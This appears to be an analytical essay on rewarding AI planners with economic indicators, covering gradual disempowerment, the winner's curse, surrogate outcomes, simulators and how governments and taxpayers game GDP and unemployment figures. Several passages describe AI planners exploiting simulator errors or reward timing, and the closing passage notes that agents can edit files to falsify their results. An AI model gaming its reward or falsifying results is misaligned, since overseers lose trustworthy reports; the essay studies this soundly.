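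In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of the polarisation and keeps running the system, the failure is one of social alignment. The system is doing what Mark wants, and better engineering would only make it more effective at that.

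A finance minister may want strong growth before an election. An AI system that delivers it by encouraging risky lending is directly aligned with the minister, because it does what the minister wants. The harm falls on whoever is borrowing or governing when the loans go bad.

The same applies to firms. Suppose one system earns a firm 10 million dollars and harms nobody, while another earns 12 million and does 5 million dollars' worth of harm to outsiders. Society gains more from the first, a net 10 million against 7 million, but the firm will choose the second and its competitors will copy it. A tax equal to the harm would cut the firm's earnings from the second system to 7 million, so it would choose the first.

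Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes of this kind, along with bans on the worst uses, impact assessments like those for new roads and airports, and rules that apply directly to AI systems. They don't treat all competition as a failure. Most societies let a firm hurt its rivals by taking their customers, as long as consumers benefit and the firm obeys the law. Their remedies depend on a government that wants to protect the people who are harmed.

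### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that governments would keep wanting to. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states now broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it.

They say two things have kept institutions that way. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, so firms need customers and workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need has often pushed them to expand schooling and political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.

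AI would reduce this dependence. If it does most of the work, people would earn less in wages, have less to spend and pay less tax. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. Automated security forces would make protest less effective. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI would also pursue those results more efficiently.

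Kulveit and colleagues then argue that we can't rely on one institution to rescue another. A state could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income, which would keep people fed and housed. But people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and AI companies could spend part of their profits on persuading it to change its policy. If these trends reinforce each other, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence decisions. This could happen without any AI system planning it, even if each one does exactly what its operator asks.

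The usual indicators might look excellent throughout. Suppose GDP triples from 100 to 300 while household spending falls from 70 to 30 percent of GDP. Households would spend 90 instead of 70, so they would be richer but have much less say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and think it could come with lower crime and more efficient public services. In their harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

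*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political equivalent, in which people keep the vote while institutions remove human judgement from their decisions because they see it as a costly bottleneck. One reason such losses are easy to miss, according to Richard Ngo (2026) in *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, is that the short-term gains from efficiency tend to be easy to count, while the value of not having to rely on others is hard to capture in economic frameworks.

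Good historical evidence supports the premise that states have needed their people. It is less certain that states would abandon people they no longer needed. The main evidence comes from rentier states, and they vary. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

### Owners, voters and regulators also select

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would by default go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, states could tax more than half of it. Davidson concedes that few people own much capital, so a small elite could still gain most of the power even if humanity as a whole did not lose it.

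Davidson also questions how strong the competitive pressure would be. A few states and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to reach an agreement, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a gradual problem would leave time to respond. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

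Davidson describes these notes as rough, and they include a scenario in which the defences fail. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and customers come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful systems would then lose market share.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or autonomy organise. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, which makes it less likely that the problem will worsen in the same way everywhere. But Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact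 was often short-lived, and resistance that fails doesn't change which systems survive.

Science is a more encouraging precedent, because its institutions have begun to change what they reward. Some journals now accept studies before the results are known, so a negative finding no longer prevents publication. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) extended the earlier simulation to test such reforms while universities still hired by publication count. In the simulation, publishing more negative results helped little unless journals treated them almost the same as positive ones. Awarding grants at random did no better in the long run than awarding them based on publications.

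Grants that depended on rigour worked much better. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates of 30 percent or more cut false discoveries by 60 percent in many cases. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous laboratories also helped considerably, at least when grants were small. Real reforms would probably achieve less, because in this model funders can see how rigorous each laboratory is and careful work no longer slows a laboratory down.

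To see how strong such a correction must be, suppose inspectors in the 100 towns find some of the pushy systems each year, after the towns have copied one another, and replace them with patient ones. If they replace one in ten, the pushy system still spreads until it runs 40 percent of the job centres. If they replace more than one in six, it dies out. With a copying advantage of 1.5 instead of 1.2, they would have to replace more than one in three to eliminate it.

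Kulveit and colleagues expect correction to get harder as AI becomes more valuable. Firms gain more by evading a rule when it costs them more, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody has measured either rate for AI systems that affect national indicators. Researchers could start with smaller cases, such as the software cities use to run job centres or benefits. They could record which systems cities renew and copy, then compare the official target with something the contract ignores, such as claimants' earnings two years later. The structural view would gain support if systems that hit the target but left people worse off kept spreading after the harm became public. If cities usually dropped those systems within a contract or two, that would suggest correction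 is faster than selection.

For whole countries, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. The most informative cases would be governments whose revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. Their argument would be stronger if public opinion then had less effect on policy, especially if countries that restricted AI lost investment and gave up their restrictions. It would be weaker if these governments stayed responsive to public opinion, or if several countries kept strict rules without falling behind.

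*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI, or temporarily handing decisions over to it, is not enough to show that people have lost control. A better test is whether they can still challenge a decision and change the arrangement. A government could test this by taking a decision back from an AI system while its indicators were still improving.

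## Whether national statistics carry enough signal to learn from

A system rewarded with GDP growth could probably work out which policies have very large effects on GDP. Ordinary policy changes are likely to have small effects, and national statistics are too few, too noisy and too influenced by other causes to reveal them. Most of the argument about indicators nevertheless assumes that the system could tell which policies raise GDP.

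Suppose twenty similar countries each try a different policy for a year. The policies' true effects on annual growth vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so the best of the twenty adds about 0.2 points. Harvests, oil prices, export orders and measurement errors also move reported growth, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The reported gains therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 1.5²), or about 1.503 points. The largest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking policy appears to add about 2.8 points.

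Hardly any of that gain is real. With normal errors, the expected true effect is the reported gain times the share of the variance that comes from the policies themselves:

2.8 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 2.25) ≈ 0.01

There is a 45 percent chance that the winning policy actually lowers growth, and about a 6 percent chance that it is the best of the twenty. A policy picked at random would have a 5 percent chance of being the best.

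More data would help, but the amount required is enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.1-point effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,760

independent country-years. Even this assumes they know exactly how fast the countries would have grown without the policy. If they have to compare adopters with an equal number of non-adopters, the total is about four times as high.

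The world's roughly 195 countries produce 1,760 country-years of data in about nine years, but these observations are not independent, because countries go through the same oil shocks and financial crises. If a tenth of the variance in the noise is common to all countries, one year of data from 195 countries carries less information than a year from ten independent ones. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes the common noise but requires a larger sample.

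The number of country-years needed to detect a policy's effect on growth is inversely proportional to the square of that effect, so about 18 would be enough for a policy that changes growth by a full percentage point. Detecting a disastrous policy from growth figures therefore takes far less data than ranking two sensible ones.

More years of data don't remove confounding, where something else affects both the policy and the outcome. Governments often cut taxes in a recession, and economies usually recover from recessions anyway. A system trained on this record would learn that tax cuts cause recoveries. Assigning policies at random would remove the confounding, but governments don't set national tax rates that way.

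Noise would also keep the simple trial-and-error program that learned to choose between two tax schedules from reliably identifying the better one. If one schedule is truly 0.1 points better and the program tries both equally often, its estimates will rank them correctly only about 53 percent of the time, even after a century. The program moves its estimates halfway towards each new figure, so older figures soon have little effect. A smaller step would average over more years, but the estimates would adjust more slowly when the economy changed.

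### The winner's curse and survivorship

Economists call this kind of disappointment the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. In the 1969 sale of oil leases in northern Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to a review summarised in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). When students bid for a jar worth $8, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, because the highest of many guesses is usually further off than the highest of a few.

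The winner's curse also affects the choice between AI systems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. After many rounds, the final score on a set of 16 questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 unused questions, while the gap with a set of 256 was 1 to 5 points. Apart from the first rewrite, most proposals were harmful, and only 4 to 39 percent improved on the version they were meant to replace.

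Over whole runs, more cautious rules for accepting changes did no better than keeping every change that scored higher. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions removed the overstatement on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A government that picks a planner by last year's growth can also run a fresh test, but it takes another year and the result will again have 1.5 points of noise.

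Survivorship bias arises when failures disappear from the record. Suppose 64 governments each hire an AI planner that has no effect at all, and dismiss it the first time growth falls below trend. After six years, on average one planner remains. Growth in its country has been above trend every year, by an average of 1.2 points. Its developer can truthfully advertise this, and a buyer who has never heard of the other 63 will put the odds of such a run happening by luck at 1 in 64. A public register that recorded every planner when it started work would correct this mistake.

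Picking winners also favours planners who take risks. If ten cautious planners produce results that vary by 1 point and ten reckless ones produce results that vary by 2, a reckless planner will have the best result of the year about 89 percent of the time, even though neither kind raises growth on average. Competition between countries would then make reckless planners more common.

### Learning from individual people

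A national statistic combines the outcomes of millions of people into one number. A system that learned from the individual outcomes would have far more observations. A government can also assign many programmes to people at random, which removes confounding.

Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, did this with job-search help in Jordan. During 2019 they enrolled 3,770 people, about half of them Syrian refugees and half Jordanians. Each person received a cash grant worth about a month's spending, information on how to show their skills to employers, a psychological nudge to keep searching, or nothing. The researchers divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience, and an algorithm adjusted the assignments as results came in:

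chance of an option = 0.8 × p + 0.05

Here p is the probability, given the results so far, that the option is best for that person's group. The 0.05 kept every option in use, so the researchers could still measure the effects of those that seemed worse. The algorithm's reward was whether the person had a wage job six weeks later.

The adaptive procedure learned very little, because none of the options had a clear effect on employment at six weeks. About 5 percent of the people who received nothing had jobs by then, and adaptive assignment improved on random assignment by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. Later surveys did find effects among Syrians. The cash grant raised their employment by 5.2 points after two months. After four months, it had raised their employment by 3.8 points, from a base of 5.2 percent, and their earnings by 65 percent. It did not help the Jordanians find work.

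Caria and colleagues then simulated the same experiment with employment at two months as the reward. About 11.2 percent of people would have had jobs with no help, 12.4 percent in an ordinary randomised trial and 13.4 percent with the algorithm, so the algorithm's gain over no help was roughly double the trial's. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulation assumes the estimated two-month effects are correct, but the algorithm clearly had little to learn from until its reward was an outcome that treatment affected.

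The six-week figure may have been inaccurate as well as early. Strangers made the six-week phone calls, while staff the participants already knew did the later surveys. The researchers suspect that refugees were more willing to mention informal work to people they trusted. Among Syrians in the group that received no help, recorded employment rose from 2.7 percent at six weeks to 9.1 percent at two months.

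Even individual data need large samples when effects are small. Detecting a rise in employment from 5 to 6 percent takes about 8,200 people in each of two groups, more than twice as many as in the whole Jordanian experiment. A national government could run a test that large because tax and benefit records cover millions of people. But it could not learn from such a test how a policy affects the whole economy. A jobseeker who gets help may take a vacancy that someone else would have filled, and a central bank can't set a different interest rate for each household.

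### Short-term stand-ins for slow outcomes

Caria and colleagues recommend that future trials consider surrogates, which are early measures that predict a later outcome. For example, doctors use tumour size when survival would take years to observe. An AI system could also learn from early measures instead of waiting a decade for each reward.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. They first use older data, in which both the early and the late outcomes are known, to find how much each early measure contributes to the late one. They then apply those weights to a new experiment:

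long-run effect ≈ γ₁ × effect on measure 1 + γ₂ × effect on measure 2 + …

Suppose a training course raises first-year employment by 4 points and first-year earnings by $500. If, in the older data, each point of first-year employment predicts 0.5 points of long-run employment and each $100 of first-year earnings predicts another 0.1 points, the predicted long-run gain in employment is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1, or 2.5 points.

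They tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that pushed welfare recipients in Riverside to take any job they could find. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Simply averaging the effect over the first six quarters would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, because the early gains faded. The surrogate index used the same six quarters of data from Riverside, with weights from three other Californian sites, and gave 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, it gave 1.1 points.

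The prediction relies on two conditions beyond random assignment. The programme must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, and those measures must predict the late outcome equally well in the old data and the new. Athey and colleagues could check both conditions because they already had the nine-year results. At six quarters the first condition held up, but the link between the early measures and the late outcome differed slightly but detectably between sites. A government that uses early measures as surrogates because the long-run results don't exist yet can't test the first condition. Athey and colleagues therefore want a library of surrogates that have matched long-run outcomes in several earlier trials.

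A surrogate is less reliable as a training target than as a measurement. The weights come from data on people whose early employment nobody was trying to maximise. Rewarding a system for the index would encourage any method of raising early employment, including placing people in three-month jobs that lead nowhere, and the old weights would overstate the long-run value of those jobs. Developers could recheck the weights as long-run results came in, but by then the system would have spent years learning from the wrong ones.

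### A language model in six simulated economies

A simulator can produce as many years of data as a planner needs. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to six standard macroeconomic models, which are sets of equations that describe how variables such as output and inflation respond to shocks over time. At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a numerical summary of how economic commentary has changed. It chooses a policy lever, such as the interest rate, and how far to move it. The simulator then advances by one period.

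The reward starts from a loss that measures how far the economy is from its targets:

loss = sum of weight × (value − target)²

reward = c × tanh(improvement) − ρ × (size of action)² − penalties

The sum runs over the targets, such as inflation and output, and over the periods of a forecast. The improvement is the fall in the loss since the last turn, as a share of the initial loss. The tanh function keeps the first term between −c and c, so one lucky turn can't dominate training. The penalties are for invalid actions and, optionally, for sharp swings in the commentary. If c is 1 and ρ is 0.1, an action of size 1 has to cut the loss by about 10 percent to offset the deduction for its size.

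An episode has four decision turns, and a rate cut on the first may not help until the last. The training method then has to work out which decision deserves the credit. Dubey and colleagues plan to compare two methods. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. If the estimate rises after the rate cut, the cut gets credit straight away. GRPO has no critic. It runs four episodes from the same starting point and scores each by its total reward, R:

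advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Every decision in an episode gets the same advantage, so a blunder on the third turn gets as much credit as a good first move. If all four totals are equal, the model learns nothing from them. The researchers expect PPO to do better, and cite text-based games in which a model of similar size succeeded 59 percent of the time when trained with PPO and 2 percent with GRPO.

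A critic doesn't help with actions the model never tries. An intervention's drawbacks come at once and its benefits come later, so small departures from doing nothing can lower the reward. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine". A model that improves by small steps may keep doing nothing, even if a larger or longer intervention would have raised the reward. They propose starting training with examples from a simple rule-based controller, so that the model has seen some useful interventions.

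All of this is still a plan. The tables that compare the trained models contain placeholders instead of results, so nobody yet knows whether PPO wins, whether the examples help or whether a model trained in one simulator copes in another. The measured results come from checks that the simulators respond to shocks and from actions that the researchers picked by hand:

| Situation and action | Size of action | Loss without it | Loss with it |
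|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, rate cut | 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession, rate cut | 0.50 | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation, rate rise (extra weight on inflation) | 0.05 | 334 | 333 |
| Stagflation, rate rise | 0.50 | 369 | 378 |
| Rising costs, rate rise | 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Four of the five textbook responses made the score worse, which shows that a short-term reward can teach a planner to do nothing. Real growth figures would have the same effect, since a new railway disrupts a city for years before it raises anyone's income. The result doesn't show that cutting rates in a recession is a mistake, because the score covered only a short period.

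### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data are an unreliable guide to the effects of new policies. When policy changes, people revise their expectations and make different decisions, so the old equations may no longer hold. Mi and colleagues give this as a reason economies are hard to model.

Suppose unemployment follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

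Suppose people have expected 2 percent inflation for decades. In the data from those years, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, so a planner concludes that raising inflation to 6 percent will cut unemployment from 5 percent to 3. This works until workers and firms come to expect 6 percent inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment then returns to 5 percent, while inflation stays at 6. The planner could not have predicted this from the old data, even with a thousand more years of it, because expectations never changed in that data.

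Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist, a tax planner for a simulated economy. They write that it "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the simulated workers learn how to behave under each new tax schedule instead of following fixed equations.

That answer works for the simulated economy, where workers adapt only by choosing differently among the actions the programmers gave them. Their skills, their tastes and the rules of the economy stay the same whatever the tax rate. A real high earner could emigrate, hide income or campaign against the government, and a real student might decide that years of medical training no longer pay. Rawat similarly argues that the AI Economist's advantage over other taxes depends on people having no responses beyond those in the model. The critique therefore still applies when anyone uses the results for a real country.

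The households in the simulator that Mi and colleagues fitted to American data imitate how real families behaved between 2014 and 2018. This makes them more lifelike, but those families were reacting to the policies of that time. A planner that proposes a very different tax system needs simulated households that both resemble real people and rethink their choices when policy changes, and neither simulator has them.

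Success in a simulator may also have little to do with reading economic data. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes, including prices and workers' possessions, with a row of ones. The planner's performance did not change. A fixed tax schedule was evidently good enough in that simulation, so the planner's results are no evidence that it could use statistics to follow a changing economy. In two of three other simulated environments, a much simpler method matched or beat the AI Economist's approach. That method mostly repeats whichever policy has scored best so far and occasionally tries another.

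### How a planner exploits a simulator's errors

A planner can run the same policy a million times in a simulator and average away the random noise. But the simulator's errors are the same in every run, so averaging doesn't remove them. A planner that searches for the highest score will tend to pick policies whose benefits the simulator overstates.

An accurate simulator is not enough to prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately, the past data come from random assignment, and the researchers evaluate the model on separate data. The action the model recommends still achieves none of the gain it predicts, because the search for the best action has moved to a region with very little data, where the model is wrong despite its high average accuracy.

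Public investment could produce the same result. Suppose each percent of GDP spent on it, up to 4 percent, adds 0.2 points to growth. Beyond that, waste reduces the total benefit, which falls to zero at 10 percent. If nearly all past governments spent between 1 and 3 percent, a straight line would fit their records almost perfectly, and testing it on held-out records would only confirm the fit. A planner using that line would choose 10 percent and predict an extra 2 points of growth, but the country would get none.

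Designers could forbid policies outside the range of past experience, but this would also rule out most of the discoveries that make AI planners attractive. They could also test the policy in simulators that the planner did not train on. Rawat describes a study in which Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted a neural network to US quarterly data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a central-bank agent inside it. The agent's simpler interest-rate rule cut the bank's loss by more than 35 percent compared with standard rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve set. When the researchers put the agent's rules into eleven other economic models, inflation and output still varied less than under the standard rules.

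That is better evidence than a high score in one simulator, because a policy that exploits one model's errors will often fail in another. It is weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would be, because economists build such models from similar theories and fit many of them to the same historical data. The agent could practise for millions of simulated quarters, but the network that simulated them was fitted to only 80 quarters of real data.

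A real trial would be more convincing, and how long it takes depends on the size of the gain the simulator predicts. If the predicted gain is one percentage point of growth a year, about 18 independent country-years should be enough to tell whether it is real, provided researchers know what growth would have been otherwise. If the predicted gain is 0.1 points, the trial needs 1,760 country-years, the same data requirement that made a simulator attractive in the first place.

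## How indicators are gamed by governments, taxpayers and AI agents

Gaming biases an indicator in one direction, because the party that gains from a better figure pushes it the same way every time. More data therefore doesn't average out the bias as it does noise, which raises the indicator in some years and lowers it in others. That party may be the AI system that sets policy, the people it governs or the government that employs the statisticians.

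Governments, taxpayers and AI agents can game an indicator by recording false numbers, changing a definition, changing who is counted, moving activity from one period to another, or using a rule in an unintended way. A check that catches one of these methods often misses the others.

### False recording

Argentina's inflation rate rose above 12 percent in 2006 and became a political problem. The economist Alberto Cavallo recounts in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021) that the government tried to find out which shops the statisticians were sampling. In January 2007, it intervened in the statistics office.

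To test the official figures that followed, Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used software that visited supermarket websites every day from October 2007 to March 2011 and recorded the price of every product. Cavallo did this in five Latin American countries and compared the results with official inflation for the same kinds of goods:

| Country | Official inflation, yearly average | Online inflation, yearly average |
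|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Venezuela | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| Argentina | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Online prices also matched the official average in Brazil and Colombia, so the method doesn't explain the Argentine gap. Prices from a second Argentine supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result, and so did a basket of 45 basic foods.

Argentina's false inflation rate also distorted other indicators. The official poverty rate for early 2011 was 9.9 percent, but it rises to 25.9 percent when the cost of living is calculated from online prices. Official real GDP growth was 10 percent a year by March 2011, but would have been 0.5 percent using online prices. The GDP correction is rough because the online prices came from supermarkets, which sell only part of what an economy produces.

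Argentina's official inflation rate still rose and fell roughly in step with inflation measured from online prices. If officials had understated every figure by the same proportion, an AI system trained on the figures could have learned which policies lower inflation. It would have learned the wrong lessons if they had understated inflation most when policy was going badly.

Independent measurement is a good defence against false recording, as long as the government can't interfere with the independent source. For example, Cavallo's software could collect Argentine prices from abroad without any official's approval.

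### Is GDP hard to game?

Defenders of GDP often say that it is very hard to game because it draws on so many sources that a government would have to falsify many records consistently. The best test of this claim compares GDP with satellite measurements of light at night. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the measurements.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asks whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, the equation is

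log(GDP) = a × log(light) + b × autocracy × log(light) + other terms

The other terms control for the level of autocracy, lasting differences between countries, and differences between years. If autocracies report GDP as accurately as democracies, b should be zero. Suppose a 10 percent increase in light is associated with a 3 percent increase in reported GDP in democracies and a 4.05 percent increase in autocracies. The autocracies' reported growth is then 35 percent too high.

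A government might report growth of 2.7 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. Martinez finds overstatement of about this size in data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52 percent over 21 years would appear to have grown by 75 percent.

Light and GDP could also diverge for innocent reasons, such as a shift from farming to industry or the spread of electricity. An earlier draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), checks several of these and finds they don't explain the gap. The gap is also larger in the year before an election and in years of weak growth, when governments have more reason to exaggerate.

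The most telling evidence comes from poor countries that receive cheap loans and grants from the World Bank. They lose access once national income per person passes a threshold, so exaggerating growth could cost them money. The gap appears in these countries only after they cross the threshold.

Autocracies exaggerate some parts of GDP more than others. Luis Martinez says in a 2022 Harris School of Public Policy interview, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, that they avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as trade. If a country invents exports, its trading partners' records will show no matching imports. Autocracies mostly inflate public investment and government spending, which only the government records.

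GDP is hard for a government to falsify when someone else holds a copy of the data, and much easier otherwise. The draft finds no gap among countries that follow the International Monetary Fund's stricter data standard. The standard may deter falsification, or governments that already report honestly may be the ones that adopt it. Revisions don't remove the gap, so waiting for revised figures would not protect an AI system trained on GDP. The estimates are averages, so they can't prove that a particular country falsified its figures.

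### Pressure on statisticians in 2025 and 2026

Democracies have more outside checks, but these depend on statisticians being able to publish bad news safely. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said without evidence that the figures were rigged.

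The revision was unusually large, but revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to replace McEntarfer and later withdrew the nomination. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

The dismissal gives future commissioners a reason to fear reporting bad news, though it doesn't show that any American figure is false. A government that had staked its reputation on an AI planner would have the same motive to pressure them. The planner would then get a higher reward without having done anything dishonest.

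### Changed definitions

A government can improve a figure without falsifying it by changing the definition. British governments changed the way they counted the unemployed about 30 times between 1979 and the mid-1990s, and nearly every change lowered the total. In 1982 the government switched from counting people registered for work to counting people claiming benefits, which removed nearly 200,000 people. The next year it let most unemployed men over 60 stop signing on, which removed about 160,000 more.

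Some of these changes had administrative reasons. For example, registration had become voluntary, so the old count would have stopped working anyway. But the changes lowered the totals without adding jobs.

The definition of GDP can be contentious too. In March 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested separating government spending from GDP while the administration was cutting federal jobs. Economists have good reasons to look at private spending separately, but changing the headline figure at that moment would have hidden any fall in GDP caused by the cuts.

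Independent measurement doesn't protect against a changed definition if the outsiders use the new definition too, because they will get the same flattering number. Continuing to publish the old series alongside the new one does protect against it. Britain had a household survey that used the international definition of unemployment, and the government made it the headline measure in 1998. An AI planner's reward could likewise keep using the definition in force when training began, especially if the planner helps draft the rules.

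### Moving people out of the count

The unemployment rate falls when an unemployed person finds a job, and it falls almost as much when that person stops looking for one. If U people are unemployed in a labour force of L, and m of them stop looking, then

new rate = (U − m) / (L − m)

The American labour force is about 170 million people. To lower the unemployment rate from 4.4 percent to 3.9 percent, a government could get 850,000 unemployed people into work, or it could persuade about 885,000 unemployed people to stop looking for work by offering them early retirement, long courses or disability benefits. The second option involves only 4 percent more people and may be far easier.

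In Britain, the number of working-age people on sickness and disability benefits roughly tripled between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, with high numbers in places that had lost mines and factories. The nation's health had not worsened enough to explain the increase. Many claimants were ill, but some would probably have been working if there had been jobs nearby, and the unemployment figures excluded most of them. It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate, since a benefit that helps sick people can also make a government's unemployment figures look better.

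Prison has a similar effect. The American unemployment survey excludes prisoners, so imprisoning people who have no job lowers the rate.

An audit would find nothing wrong with any of these figures, and an independent survey using the same definition would confirm them. A second indicator with a different denominator, such as the share of adults in work, is more useful. With about 275 million American adults outside prisons and other institutions, 850,000 new jobs would raise that share from 59.1 to 59.4 percent. If people merely stopped looking for work, it would stay at 59.1 percent.

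An AI system rewarded for a lower unemployment rate could find this method by trial and error, without understanding why it works.

### Shifted timing

Most taxes and indicators cover a fixed period, so people can gain by moving activity from one period to another. In the AI Economist, a simulation in which an AI planner sets income tax, Zheng and colleagues found that simulated high earners learned to do this without being programmed to. These earners worked much more in some tax years than in others, and paid less tax than if they had earned the same total evenly across the years.

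The trick worked because of the planner's unusual taxes. In the four-worker world, it set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower ones on part of the range above them. The table shows the effect of a simplified version, with rates of 10 percent up to 40 coins, 60 percent from 40 to 160, and 10 percent above that. Someone earns 320 coins over two years:

| Tax schedule | Tax on 160 coins each year | Tax on 300 coins, then 20 |
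|---|---|---|
| Highest rate in the middle (10%, 60%, 10%) | 152 | 92 |
| Rising rates (10%, 30%, 50%) | 80 | 112 |

Under the first schedule, a very good year followed by a poor one saves 60 coins, because more of the income falls in the low-rate brackets. When rates rise with income, uneven earnings are taxed more, which explains why Zheng and colleagues did not see the behaviour under their version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise throughout.

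Real taxpayers also choose when to sell shares or take a bonus. Audits don't prevent this, because the taxpayers report each year's income correctly. Taxing average income over several years would remove the advantage of timing, though people would have to wait longer for their final bill.

The workers in the AI Economist could lower their taxes this way, but they couldn't fake the planner's score, because it depended on the coins they actually held, not on their taxable income in any one year. The planner could therefore learn how much the behaviour lowered its score and adjust tax rates.

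A planner can exploit timing as well. The EconGym simulator can reward its tax authority for each year's growth rate. Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 120 and then falls back to 100. Growth is 20 percent in the first year and −16.7 percent in the second, so the two rewards add up to 3.3 points although GDP ends where it started. Ten such swings would earn about 33 points. Designers can prevent this by rewarding the change in the logarithm of GDP, because equal rises and falls then cancel out.

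### Exploited rules

People can game an indicator without falsifying records or changing definitions or dates. GDP excludes unpaid care, so if two parents pay each other $30,000 a year to look after each other's children, GDP rises by $60,000 even though the children get the same care as before.

The size of GDP supports the claim that it is hard to game, at least on a large scale. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so ten million parents would have to swap children and pay each other for childcare to raise it by 1 percent. But if rival planners' results differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, a subsidy that persuades one million parents to swap could decide which planner looks best.

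A few companies can distort a country's GDP without intending to. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational firms had moved patents and other assets to Ireland to lower their taxes. Irish statisticians responded with a separate measure of national income that removes most of this effect.

Taxpayers can respond to taxes in ways that look like rule-breaking but are not. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an economy based on American household data, in which a government sets taxes on income, wealth and spending. It compares households trained by reinforcement learning with two other groups, one that acted at random and one that used an older optimisation method. The trained households paid the least tax and had by far the highest utility, which rises with consumption and falls with hours worked.

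The paper calls this tax evasion, but the households could not hide income. They could choose only how much to work and how much of their money to save, and they worked and spent less than the other households. A government that mistook the fall in revenue for fraud would spend money on inspectors when the problem was its tax rates.

When people exploit a bad rule, someone has to notice how they do it and rewrite the rule. Better measurement won't help, because the measurements are already accurate. An AI system can search for new loopholes faster than a parliament can close them, so designers may need to restrict which rules it can use.

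### AI agents with performance targets

The planners in these simulations can only choose from the actions they are given. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can also edit the files that record their results, so they can falsify those results much more easily.

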